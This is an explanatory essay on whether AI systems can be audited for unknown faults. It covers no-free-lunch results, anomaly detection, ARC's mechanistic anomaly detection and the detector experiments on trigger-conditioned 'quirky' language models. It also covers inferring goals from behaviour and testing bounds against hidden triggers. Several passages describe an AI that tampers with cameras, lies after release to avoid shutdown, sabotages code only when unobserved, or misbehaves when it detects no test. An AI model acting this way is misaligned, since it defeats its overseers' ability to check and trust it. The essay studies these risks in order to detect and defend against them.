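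A more basic objection is that whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this point and reports knowing of no theorem that links the complexity of a single function to good predictions. Lattimore and Hutter's guarantee covers functions that are simple in the chosen language, so applying it to real problems requires an argument that they are simple in that language. The compression results support that argument, but only for datasets. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments did not measure where a system's failures lie. Failures could be less regular than the rest of its behaviour, since developers tend to notice and remove the regular ones first.

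### Methods that state their assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the flat average on philosophical grounds. Weighting all functions equally assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem shows only that all methods do equally well in a universe where learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that all methods also tie when averaged over all priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average needs a justification as much as the first, and that Wolpert has to supply it.

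They keep only the weaker claim, which Belot also makes, that every method using data alone fails in some situation where another succeeds. But they argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning an explicit set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. The user's assumptions are all in the model, and one can ask how well the method does given that model.

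Suppose an auditor writes down 1,000 candidate rules for predicting which inputs fail, tests n inputs drawn at random from real use, and keeps the rule with the fewest errors. On average, the chosen rule's error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln 1,000 / 2n). With 10,000 tests this is about 1.9 percentage points, whatever the true pattern of failures. If the auditor instead keeps the rule with the most errors, the same bound limits how far its error rate falls below that of the worst rule on the list, on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the same kind of answer to Wolpert's comparison of cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Similar bounds hold for many infinite sets of rules, with a measure of the set's complexity in place of the number of rules.

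This is a good defence of learning methods, and it also shows what a general method can and cannot do for an auditor. An auditor can run tests, score any list of rules against the results and keep the best one. But if none of the 1,000 rules describes the fault, this procedure returns the least bad of them. An auditor who does not know what is wrong can therefore use a general procedure, but still has to make assumptions about the fault. Leaving those assumptions unwritten does not remove them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes how a statistician without an explicit prior still introduces a bias by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order.

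Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the model itself needs justifying and that each justification may rest on further assumptions that need justifying. They also say that deep learning fits their account poorly, because a neural network's method is hard to separate from its assumptions.

### How one regularity breaks the tie

Even a modest assumption about where failures lie can make one auditor more likely than another to find them. Suppose a system has 1,000,000 inputs arranged in a ring, 1,000 of them fail, and an auditor can run 1,000 tests. If all arrangements of the failures are equally likely, every auditor who doesn't repeat tests has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

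Assume that the 1,000 failures form one unbroken block somewhere on the ring. An auditor who tests every thousandth input always finds a failure, because any block of 1,000 neighbouring inputs must contain a tested point. The auditor therefore needs no prior over the block's position. An auditor who tests the same number of inputs at random still succeeds only 63 percent of the time, and would need about 4,600 tests to reach 99 percent.

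Each auditor finds one failure on average, since each of the 1,000 tests has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The evenly spaced tests find exactly one every time, while the random tests sometimes find several in the same block and sometimes none. The extra hits don't help the auditor if one was enough.

The advantage disappears if the failures fall between the evenly spaced tests. Suppose the auditor tests inputs 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and the system fails at 1, 1,001, 2,001 and so on. The evenly spaced tests find nothing, while random tests still find a failure 63 percent of the time. A third auditor could divide the ring into 1,000 stretches of 1,000 inputs and test one random input in each.

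| Auditor's 1,000 tests | One unbroken block | Scattered at random | Just off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| Random | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| One random test per stretch | 83% | 63% | 63% |

The third auditor's 83 percent success rate is an average over the block's possible positions, and its rate is at least 75 percent for every position. For any arrangement of the 1,000 failures, it succeeds at least about 63 percent of the time. So an auditor can get part of the benefit of assuming that failures cluster and lose almost nothing if they don't. The averaging theorem still holds, because unbroken blocks are a tiny share of all possible arrangements, and the three auditors have the same average success rate over all of them.

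The benefit depends on how wide the failing region is compared with the gaps between tests. If the block contains only ten inputs, a thousand evenly spaced tests find it 1 percent of the time, and random tests find it almost as often. The auditor would need 100,000 evenly spaced tests to be certain of finding it. If only one input fails, knowing that failures cluster doesn't help, because there are no failing inputs near it to find.

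The auditor also has to know which arrangement of inputs around the ring places the failures together. Failures that form a block in one order are scattered if the inputs are shuffled. The same difficulty arises with simplicity, which depends on the language used for the description. Chatbot messages have no obvious order. Sorting by spelling puts "1 mg" next to "10 mg", while sorting by meaning puts "10 mg" next to "ten milligrams", and a fault in handling doses might follow either order or neither.

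### Systems that act on a consistent model of the world

Another possible regularity is that a system pursues some goal and acts on consistent beliefs about its surroundings. If we know that a driver wants to get home and believes the bridge is closed, we can predict the driver's route on a day we have never observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what can be predicted about AI systems in this way.

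The analysis assumes that the system behaves as if it chose the decision with the highest expected utility under a causal model of its environment. A causal model is a set of rules for how each variable depends on others. The analysis also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happens in the environment where it was observed. The observer sees the circumstances, decisions and resulting utilities, but not the causal model. The observer can rule out a decision in a new environment if, under every causal model that fits the observations, some other decision is better.

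Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B to maximise recovery. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40 percent of patients have the higher one. All of these patients recover under B, and half recover under A. If every patient also took a second drug that set blood pressure to the higher level, the observations would not show how the other 60 percent would respond. B's recovery rate could then be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, and A's anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, so B could be as much as 80 percentage points better than A or 40 points worse.

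Both possibilities fit everything the observer has seen. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models with identical observations. In the first, recovery rates with the second drug are 80 percent for B and 20 percent for A. In the second, they are 40 percent for B and 80 percent for A. A system would therefore choose B if it used the first model and A if it used the second.

If 90 percent of patients already had the higher blood pressure before the change, and the treatments worked as before among them, B would cure at least 90 percent of patients after the change and A would cure at most 55 percent. The observer could then rule out A without testing the system in the new environment. In general, if a share p of the observed cases already met the new condition, the recovery rate for each treatment is uncertain by 1 − p. For a condition seen in one case in 100,000, past behaviour gives almost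 no information about what the system would do if every case met the condition.

The bounds are tighter if the observer has seen the system in several environments, and looser if the observer knows less about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows that something about the patients will change but not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision. If the observer instead knows that the system will move to older patients, 90 percent of whom have the higher blood pressure, B could be at most 55 points worse than A. This rules out some causal models, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment.

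A system's goal may also differ from the one its developers measured. In the medical example, the system might pursue its own notion of health, which usually but not always agrees with the recorded outcome. If it counts at least 90 percent of recorded recoveries as successes, B could be up to 64 points worse than A by the system's own standard, compared with 40 points before. If nothing connects the two goals, the bounds cover the whole range and the observer can predict nothing. An auditor may be looking for a hidden goal, but useful predictions require an assumption about how far that goal can differ from the measured one.

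Some of the system's beliefs remain hidden even in the environment where the observer has watched it. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system treats its decisions as fair, meaning that, according to its causal model, the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness and large unfairness in this sense, so an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that the system "intends" to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair. Behaviour does, however, put limits on how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause.

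### Rare faults are cheap to describe

Adding one failure to a simple, well-behaved system leaves it simple. With a million possible inputs, specifying which one fails takes about 20 bits, plus a few more for an instruction such as "except at". Specifying ten randomly placed failures takes only about 178 bits. The argument that almost every function is patternless therefore counts against the flat average over all functions, in which half of all inputs fail, but not against the version with a few randomly placed failures.

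The universal prior does not make single faults unlikely as a group either. Suppose the words "except at" take c bits. Each system with one fault has a weight of about 2^−(20 + c) relative to the faultless system. There are about 2^20 such systems, so their total weight is about 2^−c, which does not depend on the number of inputs. Specifying a ten-word trigger takes about 156 bits, but there are also about 2^156 possible triggers, so the total weight is the same. Under this prior, a fault with a very rare trigger is about as likely as a fault with a common one.

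The universal prior gives an auditor some guidance on where to look, because some triggers have shorter descriptions than others. At most 1,023 inputs have a description shorter than 10 bits, and each of these has roughly 1,000 times the weight of a typical input. An auditor could test them first, starting with messages such as a single repeated word. This would find triggers that are simple in the auditor's chosen language, but not an arbitrary account code or password. Triggers with no short description have nearly equal weights, so no auditor has a much better chance than another of finding one.

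### Faults that someone has hidden

In an introductory article on the forum LessWrong, AISafety.info argues that the no-free-lunch theorems do not prevent general intelligence, because an AI only has to do well in our universe, which has a lot of structure. The problems it does worse on may be entirely random or "designed to trick it", and AISafety.info argues that nobody needs an AI to do well on those.

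This is a sound reply to people who cite the theorems as proof that general-purpose AI is impossible, but a much weaker defence of general-purpose auditing. A learner that fails on one task in 100,000 is excellent by most standards, but that task may be the one the auditor has to find. An auditor also cannot dismiss problems designed to trick it, since a developer or an attacker may have hidden a fault on purpose. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish the learning problems they discuss from adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails.

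The article also quotes David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, who thinks worst-case assumptions make these problems too easy. He argues that brute-force search is already optimal in the worst case, so the interesting work starts with average cases. That is true if we ignore how many tests the search takes. But nobody can test all 10^47 possible messages, and when the number of tests is limited, comparing methods by their worst case is not trivial. On the ring, evenly spaced tests can miss every failure, while random tests find at least one of 1,000 failures about 63 percent of the time, wherever the failures are.

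Random testing gives this guarantee even if a hostile designer knows the auditor's method, as long as the designer has to choose where the system fails before the auditor draws the tests. If the designer places the failures at random and keeps their locations secret, no auditor who sees only outputs can do better than random testing. All arrangements of failures are then equally likely, as the averaging theorem assumes. This assumption describes a deliberately hidden fault quite accurately, though it poorly describes what ordinary training produces.

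## Whether unusual behaviour indicates bad behaviour

The auditors described so far did not know where a system fails, but they could recognise a failure when they saw one. An auditor looking for "anything wrong" may not be able to do that. One substitute for judging what is bad is to flag whatever looks unusual, but the auditor must still judge which differences matter.

### Averaging over standards

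Suppose a system accepts only three inputs, and an auditor knows everything about it, including its reply to each input. A standard marks each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, so there are eight possible standards. An auditor who rejects only the first reply is right about all three replies under one standard, two replies under three standards, one reply under another three, and none under the last. An auditor who rejects all three replies, or none, gets the same totals. However many replies there are, each verdict on a reply is right under half of the possible standards.

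Examples of bad replies don't help an auditor judge other replies if the auditor gives every possible standard equal weight. Suppose an expert tells the auditor that two replies are unacceptable. Two standards fit this information, but a third reply is acceptable under one and unacceptable under the other.

Each verdict an auditor gives is right under exactly half of all possible standards for bad behaviour, even if the auditor has tested all 10^47 ten-word messages and understands every weight in the model. The arithmetic is the same as in Wolpert's theorem, but here knowing more about the system doesn't help to choose between standards. Patterns in the training data make some systems more likely than others, but they don't make any standard more correct.

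The tie applies only to verdicts on single replies. Only one of the eight standards accepts all three replies, so the verdict "this system misbehaves somewhere" is right under the other seven. But an auditor could give that verdict on every system without examining any of them.

Nobody believes that all standards are equally good, since telling a child to drink bleach counts as good under half of them. But whatever makes one standard better than another has to come from outside the system.

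### Why any two replies are equally alike

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that identifying the odd one out depends on a judgement about what matters, so an auditor who looks for unusual behaviour instead of applying a standard still has to make that judgement. His result is called the "ugly duckling theorem", after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that, without such a judgement, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

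Suppose a patient asks a chatbot three times how much to take of a medicine that comes in 500 mg tablets. Reply A is "Take one tablet", B is "Take 500 mg" and C is "Take ten tablets". If we treat each property as the set of replies that have it, there are eight properties.

| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Take" | yes | yes | yes |
| Recommends the correct dose | yes | yes | no |
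| Counts in tablets | yes | no | yes |
| Contains a number above one | no | yes | yes |
| Contains the word "one" | yes | no | no |
| Gives the dose in milligrams | no | yes | no |
| Recommends an overdose | no | no | yes |
| Is in French | no | no | no |

Every pair of replies shares two properties and differs on four. All three replies begin with "Take". A and B also both recommend the correct dose, and A and C both count in tablets. By this count, the overdose, C, is no more unusual than the other two replies. With n objects there are 2^n properties, and any two objects share 2^(n − 2) of them.

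Giving the properties different weights breaks the tie. If recommending the correct dose counts ten times as much as any other property, A and B share properties with a total weight of 11, while every other pair shares a total of 2, so C is the odd one out. Giving the extra weight to counting in tablets instead makes B the odd one out. The overdose therefore stands out only to someone who has already decided that the dose matters more than the other properties.

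An auditor could exclude the many properties that seem artificial and compare replies by a much shorter list, as people do. This avoids the theorem, but choosing the list is a way of assigning weights. The auditor also has to avoid combining the properties on the list. If we start from a few natural features, such as language and length, and add every property we can define from them with "and", "or" and "not", any two replies that differ on at least one of those features will differ on exactly half of the resulting properties.

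### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection is the main proposal for finding faults without needing a description or examples of them. A detector learns what normal examples look like from a trusted sample, then scores each new example by how far it departs from that sample.

These methods can work very well. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, reports that AUROC on one standard image collection rose from around 65 percent to nearly 99 percent in five years. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal example, so guessing scores 50 percent. One method that beat more elaborate ones used a network trained on a large collection of photographs to turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The anomaly score was the average distance between the new image's representation and the two nearest representations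 in the trusted sample.

Hoshen points out that rarity, unlike interestingness, has a precise mathematical definition. A photograph may be rare only because of a slight variation in the background. Rarity also depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length up to one metre. No square is rarer than another when measured by side length. The largest squares are the rarest when measured by area, because the areas bunch together near zero, and the smallest are the rarest when measured by the logarithm of side length.

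Measuring more attributes can make an anomaly harder to detect. In Hoshen's example, a detector learns from pictures of ordinary birds and then has to notice birds with very long beaks. A representation that contained only beak length would work best, but nobody knows beforehand that beak length matters. A representation that also covers species, pose, background and hundreds of other attributes will include beak length, but normal variation in the other attributes will hide the unusual beaks. Hoshen's "no free lunch" principle is that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, so no single representation suits every task.

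*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) provides the mathematics behind this principle. In its model, each example has d independent attributes, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly differs only in that the average of one attribute is shifted by Δ. The detector flags examples that are improbable overall, which here means those far from the centre. The squared distance from the centre averages d for normal examples and d + Δ² for anomalies, and its standard deviation grows roughly as √(2d). The difference between the averages stays at Δ² as the standard deviation grows, so at a fixed false-alarm rate the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

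The table below gives the share of anomalies caught when Δ is 3 and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of normal examples. The last column is for a different detector, which uses only the largest deviation in any single attribute.

| Number of attributes | Overall distance | Largest single deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 60% |
| 100 | 16% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 19% |

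Reiss and colleagues conclude that no detector can work for all types of anomaly, but their theorem covers only the overall-distance detector. The other detector loses sensitivity much more slowly, but this advantage depends on the fault being confined to one attribute. If the same total shift is spread evenly over 100 attributes, it catches only 8 percent of anomalies, while the overall-distance detector catches 16 percent.

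They also tested the idea on medical records with eight measurements per patient, treating healthy patients as normal and patients with diabetes as anomalies. Detection improved as they added measurements up to the fourth, then got worse with each further one. They had added the measurements most relevant to diabetes first, an order that an auditor looking for an unknown disease could not have known to use.

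In experiments on images, detectors successfully detected unfamiliar people in photographs of faces, but were poor at detecting unfamiliar expressions or cars seen from an unusual angle. Reiss and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same representations the detectors used, but with labelled anomalies, and it did better. So the representations often contained the relevant information, but the detectors failed to isolate it.

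Hoshen's remedy is to build assumptions about the fault into the detector. For security cameras, he and a colleague assumed that anomalies would involve the type of object, its speed or a person's posture, and a simple detector based on these features achieved the best results on the three most popular datasets. In another task, each picture was supposed to contain two screws, two washers and two nuts. A picture with one washer and three nuts has no abnormal part, so the detector had to compare the mix of parts and ignore their order. These assumptions are much less specific than naming a particular fault, but they still exclude some faults. For example, the camera detector would not be expected to flag a thief who walked out at a normal pace.

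A trusted sample can also contain the misbehaviour that the audit is looking for. If a chatbot flatters all its users, an anomaly detector would flag a reply that bluntly corrects the user, not the flattery. Even when harmful behaviour is unusual, most unusual behaviour may be harmless, so most of the detector's flags may be false alarms.

### Looking for a different reason inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed comparing the reasons for a model's outputs rather than judging how unusual its inputs or outputs look. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) presents this as an approach to "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.

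In the main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The predicted pictures can look the same whether the diamond stays in the vault or a thief tampers with the cameras. The auditor starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and looks for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the predictions for these cases show consistent views of one stationary object across all the cameras. For each new case, the auditor checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture does not change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the cameras are not recording the same object throughout.

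Formally, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the auditor asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] has the same causes as the variation among the trusted cases. The audit should flag only inputs that the model handles abnormally, whether or not the inputs themselves are strange. ARC hopes this would also catch a model that answers honestly in training only to avoid being shut down and then lies after release, because different mechanisms would produce the honest answers and the lies.

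When Christiano wrote, ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and he thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Even with a definition, an auditor might be unable to tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, we pick a smaller number a and check whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a. Most other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a.

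A number n with no repeated prime factors passes the Fermat test for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561, is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the same test for different reasons, and you can't tell from the result which reason applies.

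Better tests can tell Carmichael numbers from primes. One of them looks for a number between 1 and n − 1 whose square leaves the remainder 1 when divided by n. No such number exists if n is prime. For n = 561, 2^140 leaves the remainder 67, and 67² leaves the remainder 1, so 561 is not prime. But there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from the Fermat test. Someone who had learned only the Fermat test might search for a large prime with some rare property and find a Carmichael number instead. Similarly, someone using a model to search for plans that keep the diamond on camera might find one that tampers with the cameras.

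ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known method could efficiently distinguish. The same post still gives only about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. This is a personal guess about a worst-case claim. A method could fail on exotic examples and still work on most models, and the post says the problem might remain manageable for a long time.

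A former ARC researcher raises a different objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In the essay's example, thieves send a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but probably for a reason that doesn't appear among the trusted cases, so the detector raises a false alarm. The researcher suspects that even an unfamiliar drill might set it off. Colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations, but nobody could check because there was no working algorithm.

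Checking whether an AI system acted for an unusual reason can also miss bad behaviour. A system that always does whatever will gain it the most power may behave well in training and later betray its operators for the same reason. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" produces many false alarms, while a broad one might miss the betrayal. The researcher doubts that a definition avoiding both errors always exists.

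ARC's proposed solution is to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI was honestly guarding the vault, the cameras may show it empty, but they will agree with each other. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty vault. According to the essay, this test can also flag an honest AI that is protecting the cameras from a thief, because removing half of its actions leaves some cameras undefended. The test also assumes that misbehaviour takes a particular form, so it is less problem-agnostic than the original proposal.

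### Detectors tested on "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler versions of this idea. They measured whether a model's internal activity differed statistically from its activity on trusted examples, without trying to find explanations.

Researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models were meant to answer as well as they could if the name was Alice or one of 15 similar names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it was Bob or one of 15 others. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, school science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

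The trusted sample contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve new names of each kind. Every test question was therefore unfamiliar, so a good detector had to distinguish harmless novelty from the faulty mode. The science dataset accidentally made this much harder, because over 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted sample, while over 99 percent were "false" in the test.

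Some of the detectors used the model's activations. One measured their distance from the trusted average, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, compared the density of points around a new point with the density around its neighbours. Other detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if one of its internal components took on a typical value. Johnston and colleagues also tried rephrasing the question and using a probe that distinguished true statements from common misconceptions. Most detectors had access only to the trusted sample beforehand, but a few, including one called quantum entropy, could also use the unlabelled test examples.

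The table shows AUROC scores for three of the detectors on Mistral, with each detector's results combined across the model's layers. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Activations, local outlier factor | Attribution, local outlier factor | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
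| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 |
| School science | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 |

All three detectors did very well on addition, but none did well on the science questions. On the sentence-pair task, the attribution detector was excellent and the activation detector was close to guessing, but the attribution detector did worse than guessing on sentiment. Quantum entropy was the best overall, but it had access to the test examples, so it would suit an auditor reviewing past conversations better than one trying to catch a fault when it first occurs. Rephrasing the question averaged 0.506 across the tasks.

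The detectors did worse on Llama outside arithmetic. Some of the low scores arose because Llama never learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence-pair tasks. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for city populations, and on that task the activation detector still scored only 0.581 and quantum entropy 0.538.

Several results raise doubts about what the detectors were measuring. Most scores were higher in an earlier version of the experiment with only one name of each kind, which suggests that the detectors had relied partly on the name itself. On one type of arithmetic, Mistral barely changed its behaviour between names, but the detectors still separated the prompts well. They also did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. This last result could be a success, because ARC would want a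 detector to flag a correct answer reached in the wrong way, but a detector that merely noticed an unfamiliar kind of name would produce the same result.

Using several detectors together offered less protection than one would expect from their number. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the two main activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases. Attribution scores were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. The faults in their study were also simple and artificial, so the scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on faults that arise in ordinary training.

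### Whether behaviour reveals what a system wants

An auditor may want to know whether a system is trying to do something bad, as well as whether a particular reply is bad. If a coding assistant writes a program with a security hole, it may have made a mistake or committed sabotage. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't settle this kind of question. The paper is about how an AI could learn what humans want, but its argument applies to any agent observed only from outside.

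"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function R, which scores how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer knows the agent's complete behaviour π, meaning what it would do in every situation, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, such a planner exists, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. An agent that spends its life caring for the sick could therefore have any goal, if we allow it to be bad enough at pursuing that goal.

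Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations, which favours some systems over others in Lattimore and Hutter's work, doesn't exclude such contrived planners. Suppose the simplest pair that produces the observed behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe. Adding a short instruction to run that pair and reward whatever action it produces gives a different explanation, in which the agent values only doing exactly what it does. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the contrived explanation takes at most 10,050. An agent that wants nothing and acts by fixed rules has a similarly short description.

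The opposite goal is just as hard to rule out. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is at most slightly longer than the original. More observation can't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation.

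These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the contrived ones. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Both points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that a simpler one would produce the same behaviour. We could also construct contrived alternatives to any theory in physics, for example by putting the whole history of the universe into its laws, and physicists still make progress. The argument from reversed signs is stronger, because it works even if the sensible explanation is the simplest one.

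White-box access can help distinguish between goals that explain the same behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob has been betting so confidently that he may have a better one. She matches his bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he probably will. These goals are opposites, but both explain her decision. If we could read the program she follows, we could see whether it computes the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, which is hard to work out for a neural network.

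The usual solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about goals or rationality that cannot be derived from observation. Bellot and colleagues made a strong one, that a system maximises expected utility, which fixes the planner. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few weak assumptions are enough. People might label some examples of biases and state that humans are at least roughly rational. An algorithm could then learn to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias as information about human preferences, and learn the rest from them.

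In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, has almost the same form as a matter of taste. An algorithm that cannot tell biases from preferences would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves are unclear.

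An auditor with 1,000 candidate standards for judging replies might need only ten well-chosen labelled examples to find the right one, because each example can rule out half of those that remain. But if every possible standard is a candidate, a label on one reply gives no information about any other. A rule such as "do not endanger the user" excludes a huge number of standards without naming a particular fault, so an auditor can adopt it and still be largely problem-agnostic.

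For many audits, the system's motive doesn't matter, because a security hole is dangerous whether it came from a mistake or sabotage. The motive matters more for predicting what the system will do on untested inputs. An assistant that makes careless mistakes will probably make similar ones on similar tasks, while one that sabotages code only when nobody is checking could pass every test.

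## What a clean test record shows about untested inputs

A coding assistant that sabotages programs only when nobody is checking can have the same clean test record as one that never does. But if the tests resemble real use, a clean record limits how often the system can be failing.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails on a fraction e of the requests it receives in use, and an auditor tests m requests picked at random from the same traffic. Each test passes with probability 1 − e, so all of them pass with probability (1 − e)^m, or roughly exp(−em). To bring this down to h, the auditor needs about

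m = ln(1/h) / e

tests. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, h is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/e tests.

| Failure frequency | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance | Time for 95%, at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

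The formula also shows that after m clean tests, a failure frequency above 3/m is implausible, because a system that failed that often would pass all m tests less than 5 percent of the time. Three million clean tests therefore make it implausible that the system fails more than once in a million requests, but at that rate a service with a billion requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day.

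Srivastava derives this formula for AI evaluation, but it applies to any kind of fault in any system. The auditor needs to be able to recognise a failure and to sample from the inputs that occur in use, but doesn't need to know what is wrong or how many inputs the system accepts.

Software engineers described the same limit in 1993, in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both papers concern software, such as flight controls, that may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

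Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs side by side. Joint failures would be extremely rare if the programs failed independently, but experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates either. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, unless there is other evidence in its favour.

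### When the tests differ from real use

Tests rarely match real use exactly, and Srivastava worked out how badly this can mislead an auditor. In his model, a trigger appears in a fraction e of the auditor's tests and a larger fraction d of real requests. The auditor has to estimate the system's average loss in real use, where loss ranges from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst outcome). L is the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it.

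The proof needs only two models. One is safe, and the other behaves exactly like it unless the trigger is present. A fair coin decides which of them the auditor gets. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the m random tests contains the trigger, and the two models produce identical records. But their true average losses differ by at least dL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two values is off by at least dL/2, and an auditor with identical records is on the wrong side half the time. So for any auditor, the expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

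(dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million but in a tenth of real requests, L is 1, and the auditor runs 100,000 tests. Then the unsafe model's chance of a clean record, (1 − e)^m, is about 0.905, and the expected error is at least about 0.023. If the safe model's loss is 0, the other's is 0.1, so an error of 0.023 is substantial. The auditor does best by answering 0.0475 after a clean record and 0.1 after seeing the trigger at work. This gives an expected error of 0.0475 on either model, about twice the lower bound.

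The bound is this large only because the trigger is 100,000 times as common in use as in testing. Srivastava assumes that the auditor has no access to inputs from real use. If the auditor can test a random sample of real requests, e equals d, and about 30 tests give a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once. An approximate sample also helps, and Srivastava notes that it adds an error of at most τL, where τ is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in testing and its probability in use.

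A developer with logs of real traffic can therefore often avoid the bound, at least for its existing users. This is harder before a launch or when users change their habits. It may be impossible if the model can recognise a test and misbehaves only when it finds no sign of one.

An auditor can also choose inputs freely instead of sampling them. Srivastava's bound for this case is (eL/4)(1 − me). With the same numbers, that is about 0.0000002, a hundred thousand times smaller. To hide the trigger from an auditor who may test anything, he places it at random, so that every input has the same probability e of being a trigger. Srivastava explains that real requests then also contain the trigger with frequency e on average, so it can't be rare for the auditor and common in use.

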